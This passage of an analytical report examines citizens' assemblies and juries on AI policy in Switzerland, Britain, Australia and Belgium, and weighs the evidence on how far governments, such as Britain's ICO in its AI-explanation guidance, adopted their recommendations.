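The Swiss assembly was the largest of the three and had the broadest task. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking regions. Of the residents contacted, 734 completed a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. A weighted lottery then selected 40 people, whose politics ranged from far left to far right. The lottery corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers. University graduates, for example, made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group.

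The 40 participants met over two weekends. On the first, they heard from Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL centre; Olga Baranova of CH++, a technology policy group; and two members of parliament. The participants also drew up eight clusters of issues. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five, set objectives for each and drafted proposals, editing the text on a large screen. The report gives a total of 20 proposals, though its English version lists 19.

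Some of the proposals are concrete. The members wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether companies follow ethical rules, and a task force of officials, police and independent experts to fight cybercrime. They also proposed that providers whose AI causes lasting job losses pay a tax or levy, and that authors be able to refuse to let AI use or modify their work. Other proposals are only loosely connected to AI policy, such as more funding for sports clubs, theatre and scouts so that people go on meeting one another in an age of AI. That proposal reflects a strong feeling among the members, who wrote in the preamble that they did not want an "all-AI" world and urged everyone to keep human friends.

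The assembly's proposals hardly address the worry about uncontrollable AI that many people had expressed in the questionnaire. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When asked to pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. In its preamble, the assembly asks for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, but none of its proposals explains how to set or enforce them.

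One possible reason is that ticking a box about uncontrollable AI is easier than thinking of something to do about it, as the assembly members had to. They may also have cared more about jobs and copyright once they had to choose. Or they may have lacked information about loss of control, which is not among the speakers' topics listed in the report, although digital sovereignty, data security and regulation are.

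The two members of parliament who addressed the assembly, Isabelle Chappuis and Gerhard Andrey, have since joined colleagues from every group in the lower house in a statement on the AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that they want the talks to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of declarations. The article does not link their demand to the assembly. The politicians were more specific about extreme risks than the citizens were, which is some evidence against the expectation that lay panels will raise dangers that parliaments neglect.

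### How specific the recommendations are

A fair test of a recommendation is whether an outsider could tell, a few years later, if anyone had carried it out. The three panels covered some of the same topics, so their wording can be compared.

| Subject | People's Panel, Britain | Jury, Australia | Assembly, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees AI | "A global governing body for AI" | An "independent decision-making body" for a health AI charter, with a chair independent of the health system and investors | "A new federal office for AI and new technologies" |
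| Openness | "Stakeholders acting with transparency at all times" | Developers disclose a system's "training dataset, flaws and limitations of use" to the regulator | A label to prove that a person made a work |
| Work | "A safe transition, with training" | Staff trained on each system "before clinical use" | "Tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI" |
| Public education | Awareness raising "from the classroom to the home" | A "comprehensive and fully funded community education program" | Courses on data protection, scams and the dangers of AI "from childhood and for all ages" |

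The Australian jury's recommendations are the easiest to check. An auditor could find out whether developers had disclosed their training data, or whether nurses had been trained before they used a new tool. But a health department could follow the jury's call to "encourage and consider" open source software by considering it and doing nothing more.

The Swiss assembly was better at proposing institutions than at specifying what they should do. A government could, for example, create a federal AI office that never stops a dangerous product. The proposed levy is bolder, but someone would have to work out how many of a firm's job losses were due to AI, which economists find difficult.

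The British recommendations are the vaguest, as the evaluation found. "Transparency at all times" would be impossible to audit, and no company could comply with it literally without publishing its trade secrets. The flight recorder is much better because it specifies when information should be released and what should stay protected, but the panel offered it only as an example. The request to keep the panel going was easy to check, and a later group of six, recruited differently, met it at best in part.

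The Australian jury's narrower question probably accounts for much of the difference between its results and those of the British People's Panel. The jury also had more than twice as many members, and because a regulator already approves medical software, they could attach conditions to an existing procedure. The People's Panel had to respond to an entire week of events in about three days. The Swiss assembly, however, produced a fair amount of detail on a broad question. With only one panel of each kind, in three countries, nobody can separate the effect of the question from that of time, size or the quality of facilitation.

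### How far they concern AI safety

All three panels dealt with AI safety if the term includes everyday failures and misuse. The Australian jury spent much of its effort on safety. It demanded continual evaluation, mandatory reporting and independent research, which are safety measures like those medicine already applies to drugs. The clearest examples from the Swiss assembly are the audit body and the cybercrime task force. The global body and the flight recorder on the British list could both help with dangerous models.

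None of the panels said when a company should refrain from releasing a frontier model, how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable, or who should be able to order a shutdown, but no organiser had asked them to. The case for lay judgement is supposed to be strongest on these questions, and success with medical AI is only weak evidence that a panel could answer them. The Australian jurors could compare medical AI with existing care, since doctors already diagnose disease and make mistakes at a known rate. There is no such baseline for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, or one that might escape its developers' control. A panel would have to choose a tolerable level of risk without one, or borrow a level from aviation or nuclear power and decide whether the comparison holds.

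### Whether experts had already said it

Others had already proposed similar versions of most of the recommendations. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. In 2017, the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight recorder, and Bill Gates suggested taxing robots that take people's jobs. The American Authors Guild launched a label for human-written books in January 2025, ten months before the Swiss assembly asked for a label for human creation.

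Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive of techUK, said much the same to the People's Panel, but more kindly. He congratulated the members on getting to the most important points, called some of these "very much part of the debate", and said their crucial point was the need to involve people.

Carter and colleagues make a similar comparison for Australia. The country's medical regulator already evaluated training data when it assessed AI software, which was part of what the jury wanted. The jury went further by asking for a charter and an independent body for health AI, and for checks on how systems affect patients, clinicians and the health system. Like the Australian jury, two earlier British panels had called for independent evaluation, clear accountability and protection against bias. One was a 29-person jury on automated decisions in 2018, and the other was a 50-person council on biometric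 technology that began in 2020 and deliberated for 60 hours over nine months.

Separate panels may agree because informed citizens reach similar conclusions, or because the panels heard similar experts. People who have just spent several days listening to specialists are likely to give familiar advice. This is reassuring in one respect, since a panel that had badly misunderstood the subject would have come up with odder ideas.

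Judging by these three panels, lay people mostly assess which existing ideas matter and on what conditions, and seldom find a danger or a remedy that specialists have missed. In 2019, two juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate, and they preferred accuracy only in the health scenarios. An engineer could have told the jurors about this trade-off, but could not have worked out how their preference would vary with the setting.

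### How far the organisers shaped the results

Panels also tend to agree with the people who convene them. Connected by Data, which convened the People's Panel, campaigns for public involvement in decisions about AI, and the panel asked for a role for citizens in three of its seven recommendations. EPFL's AI centre organised the Swiss assembly, and the centre's co-director gave the opening lecture, which covered Swiss AI initiatives and open models. The members then asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL and Apertus, an open Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build.

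The four expert witnesses at the Australian jury co-wrote the article that reports its findings, and the chief facilitator was the lead author. The organisers made bias a main discussion topic, alongside benefits and harms, and fairness was then one of the jury's two most frequent concerns.

None of this proves that anyone steered a panel. The Australian experts reviewed drafts of each other's talks, and one of the four talks was about the risks and harms of AI. People who volunteer to deliberate probably already favour public involvement. In the Swiss questionnaire, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so members may have wanted to fund EPFL before hearing from it. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but a high score doesn't rule out an unbalanced programme, because members cannot easily notice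 what an organiser has left out.

The best check would be to give the same question to two panels run by different organisers, ideally one who wanted stricter rules for AI and one who wanted looser ones. If both panels reached similar conclusions, it would be harder to attribute those conclusions to the organisers.

### Changes in knowledge and opinion

There is little evidence on what members learned. Carter and colleagues report no survey of jurors before and after the Australian process, so we can only infer what jurors learned from their recommendations, which suggest they learned a lot. For instance, the jurors' background notes mention that some models can identify strokes caused by a blockage in a large blood vessel but miss those in small ones, and that clinicians need to know this. Few people would know that before joining a jury. The notes don't show how many of the jurors understood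 it.

In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies, who organised the People's Panel, say that fear was the members' main emotion about AI at the start and that it gave way to understanding and hope. An organiser's impression of 11 people is weak evidence of how their feelings changed, and fear and hope do not measure what they knew about AI.

The Swiss organisers measured attitudes in an exit survey of 39 members. On average, participants reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. There was no comparison group that skipped the assembly, so we cannot tell how much of the shift came from deliberation and how much from enjoying four days as guests of an AI centre. A more favourable view is also not necessarily a better-informed one. Members may have learned that some of their fears were mistaken, or they may have heard too little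 about real dangers.

Participants' opinions don't always move in the same direction. The six members of the Public Voices in AI panel spent far longer on the subject than most participants do. By their own account, published by Connected by Data, some had become more optimistic about AI and others more concerned.

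## How often citizens' recommendations are adopted, and how influence is measured

Suppose a citizens' panel recommends that AI companies report dangerous incidents to a regulator, and a year later the government requires them to do so. The panel may have persuaded ministers, or the ministry may have drafted the requirement before the panel met. The policy is congruent with the recommendation either way, but the panel influenced it only in the first case.

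Congruence between a panel's recommendations and government decisions is much easier to establish than influence, because it only requires comparing the panel's report with the law. Establishing influence requires a judgement about what the government would have done if the panel had never met. Jacquet and Van der Does's systematic literature review, *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (2020), found that scholars had understood the consequences of mini-publics as congruence with decisions, consideration in policy-making, or structural change. A panel can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a minister may spend weeks considering a proposal before rejecting it, and a panel whose proposals all fail may still lead a parliament to set up a permanent panel.

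Even congruence, the match between recommendations and policy, is hard to judge when a government weakens a recommendation. For example, a panel might recommend that companies report incidents, and the government might require them to report only those that killed someone. Whether this counts as adoption depends on what the panel was trying to achieve, and careful researchers could easily disagree.

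### Influence through public debate

A panel can also affect policy by changing what the public thinks. Few mini-publics become as well known as the citizens' assembly that recommended changing Ireland's constitution before the 2018 referendum on abortion. An exit poll of 3,779 voters found that 66% were aware of the assembly. According to the OECD, 70% knew that its members were randomly selected.

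Even in Ireland, it is hard to say what the assembly changed. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* that politicians already widely recognised the need for change but feared a backlash from voters, and the assembly let them share the responsibility. On this account, the assembly made a referendum safer to call and perhaps brought it forward.

Pfeffer and two colleagues also tested whether a panel's endorsement can win support for an unpopular policy. In survey experiments in the United States and Germany, they told people that a citizens' assembly, the government, environmental groups or scientists had endorsed a carbon tax. When the tax would cost households about $50 a month, an endorsement from any of these sources raised support. Scientists had the largest average effect, and the citizens' assembly did no better than the government or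 the environmental groups. If the same holds for AI, a panel's endorsement could win some support for a costly safety rule, but an endorsement from scientists could probably win more without anyone paying for an assembly.

### How researchers trace influence

The first step in measuring influence is to find out what the authority was already doing. Pfeffer and colleagues did this for climate assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and Berlin. Two coders compared 490 recommendations with government policy, using 410 documents such as laws, strategies, official responses and news articles. They judged that 328 recommendations (67%) went further than existing policy and 132 (27%) were roughly the same. One was less ambitious, and the coders could not classify the other 29. By counting existing policies as adoptions, the governments could therefore have claimed an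 adoption rate of 27% without changing anything.

The next step is to follow a recommendation through documents, interviews and surveys of experts. Pfeffer's team drew on Bayesian process tracing, which asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the panel had mattered, and how likely if it had not. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% probability that the panel caused the incident-reporting rule, then finds an email in which an official credits the panel. If there was a 60% chance of finding such an email had the panel mattered, and a 10% chance otherwise, the probability of influence rises to 60%:

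(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6

A minister's speech thanking the panel would barely change the estimated probability that the panel influenced the rule, because ministers thank panels whether or not they plan to follow their advice. Finding a draft of the same rule written before the panel met would lower it sharply. The researcher still has to estimate the probabilities, but readers can see the estimates and dispute them.

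Pfeffer concludes that assemblies rarely had a causal effect on decisions. When they did, they shifted the balance of power between political actors or sped up action, mainly where political leaders had delegated authority to the assembly and actively supported it. Such leaders may well have already wanted stronger climate policy, so it is difficult to separate the assembly's contribution from theirs.

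### What the general figures show

The OECD's 2020 study is more encouraging, but it measures only whether recommendations were implemented, not why. Among 55 processes with data, authorities implemented all the recommendations in 36% of cases, more than half in another 40%, and none in 11%.

These figures leave out 234 of the study's 289 processes. Authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in about 42 of the 55 known cases. If they did so in none of the other 234, the share would fall from 76% to 15%. That is surely too pessimistic, but organisers have more reason to record good outcomes, and much of the OECD's data came from a network of people who run, study and advocate such processes. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also included only processes that a public authority had initiated and where decision-makers had agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them. The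 figures are therefore weak evidence about panels convened by researchers or campaigners, such as the British, Australian and Swiss panels on AI.

Reported adoption rates can differ even for a single process. In 2014, a group of 43 Melbourne residents advised the city council on a ten-year plan worth A$5 billion. The OECD reports that the council accepted ten of the residents' eleven recommendations (91%), but also that it accepted 95% of their proposals. Both figures could be right if the second counts parts of recommendations separately.

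Claims about results also need care. The OECD credits a 47-member jury in South Australia with helping to reduce fatal and serious road injuries by 28%. But it measures the fall from a peak in 2012, and the jury met in 2014, so some of the fall may have come before the jury met. Injuries also often decline after an unusually bad year.

The OECD's database has since grown to 733 cases up to 2023, according to its *Innovative citizen participation*, which gives no new adoption rate. Research on particular subjects is less encouraging than the 2020 figures. *Democratizing food systems* (Ubertino, Dureau and colleagues, 2024) found 24 case studies of mini-publics on food policy, but only a handful of these mini-publics led to documented reforms. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2025), a report from the London School of Economics and Dublin City University, reviewed 121 articles on mini-publics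 about climate and energy and found gaps in the research on how they affect justice, accountability, expertise and people's thinking.

Published studies may also favour the successes. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* describes how academics who both advocate and study deliberation may find it hard to criticise a process in public.

### Which proposals survive

The most detailed study of what happens to individual proposals, *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018), followed proposals from 39 participatory processes that local councils in the Spanish regions of Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. Most were not mini-publics but other processes, such as participatory budgets (in which residents decide how to spend part of a council's money), strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations.

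The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each process. In 2014, at least three years after the processes, they used official records, media reports and 162 interviews with officials, politicians, participants and others to find out what had happened to the proposals. They excluded proposals on which important informants seriously contradicted each other, and they did not count a council's promise to act as implementation. Of the 555 proposals with reliable information, councils had fully implemented 36%, implemented about 32% partly or in altered form, and rejected or abandoned about 32%.

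Font and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how a proposal's features affected its chances.

| Feature | Rejected | Partly implemented or modified | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits existing policy | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Challenges existing policy | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Low cost | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| High cost | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Both politicians and officials strongly in favour | 20% | 34% | 46% |
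| Only one of them, or neither, strongly in favour | 50% | 33% | 17% |

Funding from outside the council also raised the chance of full implementation, from 31% to 49%. Proposals from participatory budgets had a 51% chance, compared with 30% for those from other processes, probably because the council had already set the money aside and residents often oversaw how it was spent. Processes with facilitators, outside consultants and good information also did better. The size and wealth of the town made no detectable difference.

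This looks like cherry-picking. Councils mostly carried out proposals that were cheap, familiar and already popular with politicians and officials, and Font and colleagues think councils would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals anyway. The best evidence of influence is therefore the 17% chance of full implementation for proposals that lacked strong support from both politicians and officials. Even this figure depends partly on interviews held years later, in which officials who had carried out a proposal may have overstated how much they originally supported it.

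National governments may not choose among recommendations the way Spanish councils do. If they do, a panel that asks for leaflets about AI is much more likely to get what it asks for than one that asks for an independent inspectorate with its own laboratories.

### The French convention's 149 proposals

The French climate convention shows how much an adoption rate depends on how adoptions are counted. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020 to find socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly through regulations.

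The convention made 149 proposals. In June 2020 Macron accepted all but three: a levy on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a new preamble to the constitution. The government then prepared a climate bill. In March 2021, while parliament was debating it, the environmental news site Reporterre reviewed the proposals and judged that the government had taken up 10% unchanged, modified or weakened 37%, and rejected 53%. The bill became law in August 2021.

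| What counts as adoption | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| The president accepted the proposal | 98% |
| The government took it up at least in part | 47% |
| The government took it up unchanged | 10% |

Supporters of the government could cite the first figure and critics the last. The middle figure depends most on the coder's judgment, because it counts a small wording change the same as a change that removes most of a proposal's effect.

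All three figures also count every proposal equally. One of the convention's most far-reaching proposals was to make energy renovation of buildings compulsory by 2040. A government could reject it, adopt 100 minor measures and still report an adoption rate of 67%. In February 2021, the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10, and rated its decisions 2.5 for bringing France closer to the emissions target. Members naturally want their work adopted, but their scores, unlike a simple count, reflect the importance of what the government left out.

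None of these rates measures influence. The convention recommended ending domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, and when the ban took effect in 2023 it covered only three routes. The government had already used that limit in spring 2020, before the convention reported, when it demanded that Air France give up short domestic routes in return for emergency loans. So although the law looks like a diluted version of the recommendation, the convention did not set its limit. It may have helped to turn a condition on one airline into a law for all of them.

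An adoption rate also leaves out whatever a panel decided not to propose. Pfeffer notes that the French convention avoided carbon taxation, which had set off the Yellow Vest protests a year before the convention met. A panel that avoids the most contested measures will probably have more of its proposals adopted, even if its advice is no better.

### Mitochondrial donation and the NICE Citizens Council

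Two British health bodies have used lay people's judgement on technical subjects, and how each body used it is fairly well documented.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment, ran a public dialogue on mitochondrial donation in 2012. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Faults in that DNA can cause severe disease that children inherit from their mothers. Doctors can avoid passing on the faults by moving the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter may pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

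The authority held workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, where about 30 people in each city met twice. It also surveyed nearly 1,000 people, held open meetings and invited anyone to complete a questionnaire. A separate panel of scientists assessed safety. Most people who answered the open questionnaire opposed the treatment, while workshop and survey participants were broadly in favour. In March 2013 the authority advised ministers that there was general support for allowing the treatment if it was safe enough and properly regulated. The House of Commons approved it in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128.

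The authority's advice relied on the dialogue, but it is less certain that the dialogue changed the law. In 2008 Parliament had given ministers the power to permit the treatment, and in 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, had judged it ethical if it proved safe. The dialogue probably gave ministers an answer to opponents who pointed to the questionnaire. A hostile result might have delayed the vote, but nobody can test that.

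Experts and lay people could divide the work because the treatment remained illegal until parliament acted. This left time to ask the public whether it should go ahead, and their answer could inform a clear legal decision. A company can usually release a frontier model without waiting for a public consultation or a legal decision.

The other body was the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what treatments the National Health Service should pay for. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council left the evidence on individual drugs to specialists and advised on general questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should affect the decision. It concluded that NICE should not value health more at one age than at another, but could consider age where it affected a treatment's benefits or risks. NICE included this principle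 in its guidance on social value judgements.

NICE did not always follow the council's advice. Most of the council wanted it to consider the "rule of rescue" in exceptional cases. This is the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger, whatever the cost. NICE declined because the money would come out of other patients' care. The refusal shows that the council did not simply tell NICE what it wanted to hear. The advice on age is weaker evidence of influence, since a public body wary of discrimination might have adopted a similar principle anyway.

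Policy matched some of the council's advice only much later. In 2008 the council said that NICE should take the severity of an illness into account. NICE introduced a general weighting for severity in 2022, after years of argument over expensive drugs for dying patients. A researcher checking in 2010 would have found no match, and so much time has now passed that there are many other possible causes to rule out.

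The council last met in 2015, after 13 years, and no longer existed by 2022. It had a direct route into NICE's guidance, but it ended without a vote in parliament. NICE later turned to a programme called NICE Listens, which recruits people for one topic at a time.

### What happens when an authority ignores a panel

Experiments support the prediction that ignoring citizens' advice can leave an authority less trusted than if it had never asked. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found a small-scale version of this effect in a game where one player divided $20, keeping $17 and giving the other person $3. Recipients thought the decision-maker was less fair if they had been allowed to say something beforehand than if they had been given no say.

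For *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2022), van Dijk and Lefevere showed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, invented newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. Some read that a panel of 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures, and that the government had adopted both, one or neither. Others read that the government had decided without a panel. Respondents, surveyed in summer 2020, then rated the government and its decision on seven-point scales. The table shows how average ratings differed from those for a government that had discussed the matter only internally.

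| Rating | Both recommendations adopted | Neither adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the government | No clear effect | −0.24 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |

The harm from ignoring the panel was about as large as the benefit from following it. Even respondents who liked the measures the government chose instead thought the process was less fair. Following the panel no longer produced a clear gain in trust when the comparison was a government that had consulted experts and interest groups.

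Partial adoption also seemed to lower ratings, by 0.15 to 0.32 points compared with having no panel. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory, but it matters because partial adoption is so common. At the OECD's rates, 36% of panels have all their recommendations implemented, 11% have none implemented, and the other 53% have some implemented. Applying the experiment's effects to those shares gives an average change in perceived fairness of between −0.01 and +0.08 points, which is close to zero. The true average could be higher, since carrying out nine recommendations out of ten may please people more than carrying out one of two.

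The respondents came from a volunteer survey panel that overrepresented men and older, better-educated and politically interested people, and they were reacting to an invented case about transport. Everyone who rated a citizens' panel had just read about it, so a panel that few people hear of would presumably do less good or harm. The experiment did not test whether a government can soften the reaction by giving its reasons, so it doesn't show how much a formal response would help.

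The experiment suggests that a body considering commissioning a panel on AI should first work out which decisions are still open and how much unwelcome advice it could accept. If a ministry has already decided to license frontier models, it would do better to ask the panel what the licence should require than whether to have one. A narrow question that the ministry will act on is less likely to backfire than a broad one that produces 40 recommendations and few changes.

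## What governments and regulators did with citizens' advice on AI

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), left an unusually clear record of how it used citizens' advice on AI. In April 2018 the government asked it and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect, such as someone refused a loan by a bank's software. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* describes the two citizens' juries they held to prepare the guidance, jointly with a patient safety research centre in Manchester. Unlike most panels on AI, the juries reported to the officials who had to write the guidance, and did so before it was drafted.

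### What the British jurors decided

Each jury had 18 members and met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each juror received £500. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that the organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and selected 36 of the 451 applicants. They matched the group to the population on traits such as age and schooling, and to a national survey on comfort with automated decisions. This recruitment was looser than sortition because only people who saw the advert could apply.

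The jurors had to decide whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. In each of four settings, they chose between three hypothetical systems: one that was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions fully, one that was right 85% of the time and explained them partly, and one that was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

| Setting | Full explanation, 75% accurate | Partial explanation, 85% accurate | No explanation, 95% accurate |
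|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors wanted a fast and correct answer. They thought an explanation would be of little use to patients, who couldn't change the medical facts. A rejected job applicant, however, could use an explanation to improve or to challenge an unfair decision. No juror thought every AI decision needed an explanation.

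The two juries voted alike except on recruitment, where the Coventry jury gave 14 of its 18 votes to the middle system and the Manchester jury split evenly between all three. If the ICO had held only one jury, it could have formed a different view of what the public wanted from employers.

### How much of it reached the guidance

When the ICO published the juries' findings in June 2019, Hubbard promised that they would feed directly into the guidance (*When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, 2019). The guidance appeared in May 2020 (Hackston, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*, 2021). It lists five "contextual factors" for organisations to consider when deciding what to explain. In *What are the contextual factors?*, the ICO attributes these to its own research, "particularly with members of the public". Most of them closely follow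 the jurors' reasoning.

| Factor | What jurors said in 2019 | What the ICO advised in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Explanations matter more in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine | People may want to know different things in criminal justice and in health care |
| Data | Patients can't change the medical facts, but applicants can improve | Explain the reasoning where people could change their behaviour; medical data are more "fixed" |
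| Urgency | Treat the patient first and explain later | When time is short, tell people what happens next and that the system is safe |
| Impact | Accuracy comes first when a life is at stake | For serious decisions, reassure people about safety and fairness |
| Audience | Some people may not understand a complex explanation | Fit the explanation to what people already know |

This is better evidence of influence than a minister's thanks, because the ICO credited the public in the working part of the document and their reasoning is recognisable. According to Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Draft Guidance On Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, the emphasis on context was already in the interim report and remained central to the draft.

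But the ICO naturally wanted to show that it had listened, and two of van der Veer's co-authors worked there. In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute had also held three round tables with 57 people, mostly from companies, who also said that context mattered. The advice on audience probably came more from those round tables than from the jurors. Officials could also have worked out on their own that a stroke patient and a job applicant want different things.

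An official would have had more trouble guessing how strong the jurors' preference was. In the two medical settings, 64 of the 72 votes went to the system that explained nothing. Professionals might well have expected the opposite. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred AI that could explain itself, although nobody had asked them to give up accuracy for it. So it is reasonable to conclude that the juries influenced the guidance, at least in how much it varies between settings.

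The ICO only partly adopted the jurors' preference. It still recommends giving reasons for many medical decisions, and for serious or urgent ones it mainly changes which kind of explanation comes first. Data protection law would have prevented it from going much further, since people have rights to information about some automated decisions whatever a jury thinks. The jurors also got little of what they most often asked for, public education or awareness, which accounted for six of their top ten ideas for building confidence in AI. The guidance suggests that organisations could help by telling people about AI in advance, which is much less than the broadcasts and school lessons the jurors had in mind.

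A flaw in the exercise may also have carried over into official advice. The ICO acknowledged that the choice between accuracy and explanation was partly artificial, because a system can sometimes provide both. Some round-table participants doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed themselves. Jurors also heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker in the medical cases, but from recruiters and criminal justice specialists in the others. Hearing from a job applicant rejected by software might have changed some votes.

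### The present status of the guidance

The ICO's guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has never been binding. In *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, the ICO describes it as good practice and not a statutory code. After Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, the guidance carried a notice that it was under review. It was still online in July 2026. The ICO's June 2026 list of guidance in development included an update of its separate guidance on automated decisions, but no new version of *Explaining decisions made with AI*.

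A statutory code may eventually matter more. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner has had a legal duty since 12 May 2026 to prepare a code on AI and automated decision-making. The ICO (2026) lists the code among its priorities for 2026/27, and Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) advises companies to start assessing their use of AI now. If the code keeps the five factors, the jurors' reasoning will carry more legal weight than it did in 2020. But the juries' influence would be indirect if the ICO kept the factors by copying its old guidance without looking at the juries again.

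### The Belgian panel and the finished AI Act

Belgium's foreign ministry convened 60 residents in early 2024, when the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. It asked them how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers sent 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 positive replies, according to *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, which the Belgian presidency published in 2024. This 7% positive response rate was several times the rate for the Australian and Swiss panels' letters. A third of the places were for people aged 16 to 24, and members received €320 for three weekends.

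The ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, said it wanted to find out whether the EU's AI Act had adequately addressed citizens' concerns, but by then it was too late to change the Act much.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2023 | EU institutions reach a deal on the AI Act |
| 24–25 February 2024 | The panel meets for the first time |
| 13 March | The European Parliament approves the Act |
| 20–21 April | The panel adopts its nine messages |
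| 21 May | The Council gives the Act its final approval |
| 25 May | The panel presents its report |
| 27 June | EU leaders adopt their strategic agenda for 2024–2029 |

The panel's official purpose was to inspire the EU's strategic agenda, a short statement of its priorities. The agenda was still undecided in May, but only a month remained before it was settled.

The nine messages, which members agreed on almost unanimously, cover work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human control. Members disagreed with the AI Act most directly about deepfakes, which are fake AI-generated images, video or sound of real people. The Act mainly requires people to label deepfakes, while the panel wanted the EU to treat them as high-risk. The panel also wanted people to be involved throughout important decisions made with AI,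 instead of only approving the result. On global agreements, members suggested that willing countries go first and let others join later, as countries had done with landmines.

Some of the panel's other ideas already existed. Members wanted Europe to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that break its rules, a power that the AI Act gives to national authorities. *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, wrongly states that the Act does not mention AI's environmental impact. The Act requires companies to document the energy consumption of general-purpose models.

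The organisers had suggested that members write a "vision" instead of recommendations, because AI was changing so fast that detailed proposals might soon be out of date. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel, describes the result as a general direction. The report was easy to welcome because a government can claim to share a vision of AI that helps people without replacing them, whatever policies it adopts. The members also added some more definite "avenues to explore", such as an eco-label for AI systems and a tax on profits from AI. People could check whether a government had adopted these.

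### What followed the Belgian panel

At the handover, Prime Minister Alexander De Croo said the results could feed into EU policy, according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, and the Commission's vice-president, Dubravka Šuica, said they could inspire every level of government. Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told the panel that some of its ideas were already in the Act, but that others, such as those on education, were new.

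None of them accepted or rejected the messages one by one. Two weeks later De Croo's party did badly in the federal election and he resigned, so the panel lost its most senior supporter. His promise in a speech did not bind the next government to answer, though requiring a formal response by a deadline might have.

The strategic agenda names AI among the technologies in which Europe should build its own capacity, and in February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Both match the panel's call for more ambition and investment, but there is no evidence that the panel influenced either. European leaders were already worried about falling behind the United States and China, which gave them reason to spend more on AI without a panel's advice. The Act passed with the deepfake labelling rule that the panel had called inadequate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed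 delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include its main requirements on human oversight, although the panel had asked for more human control.

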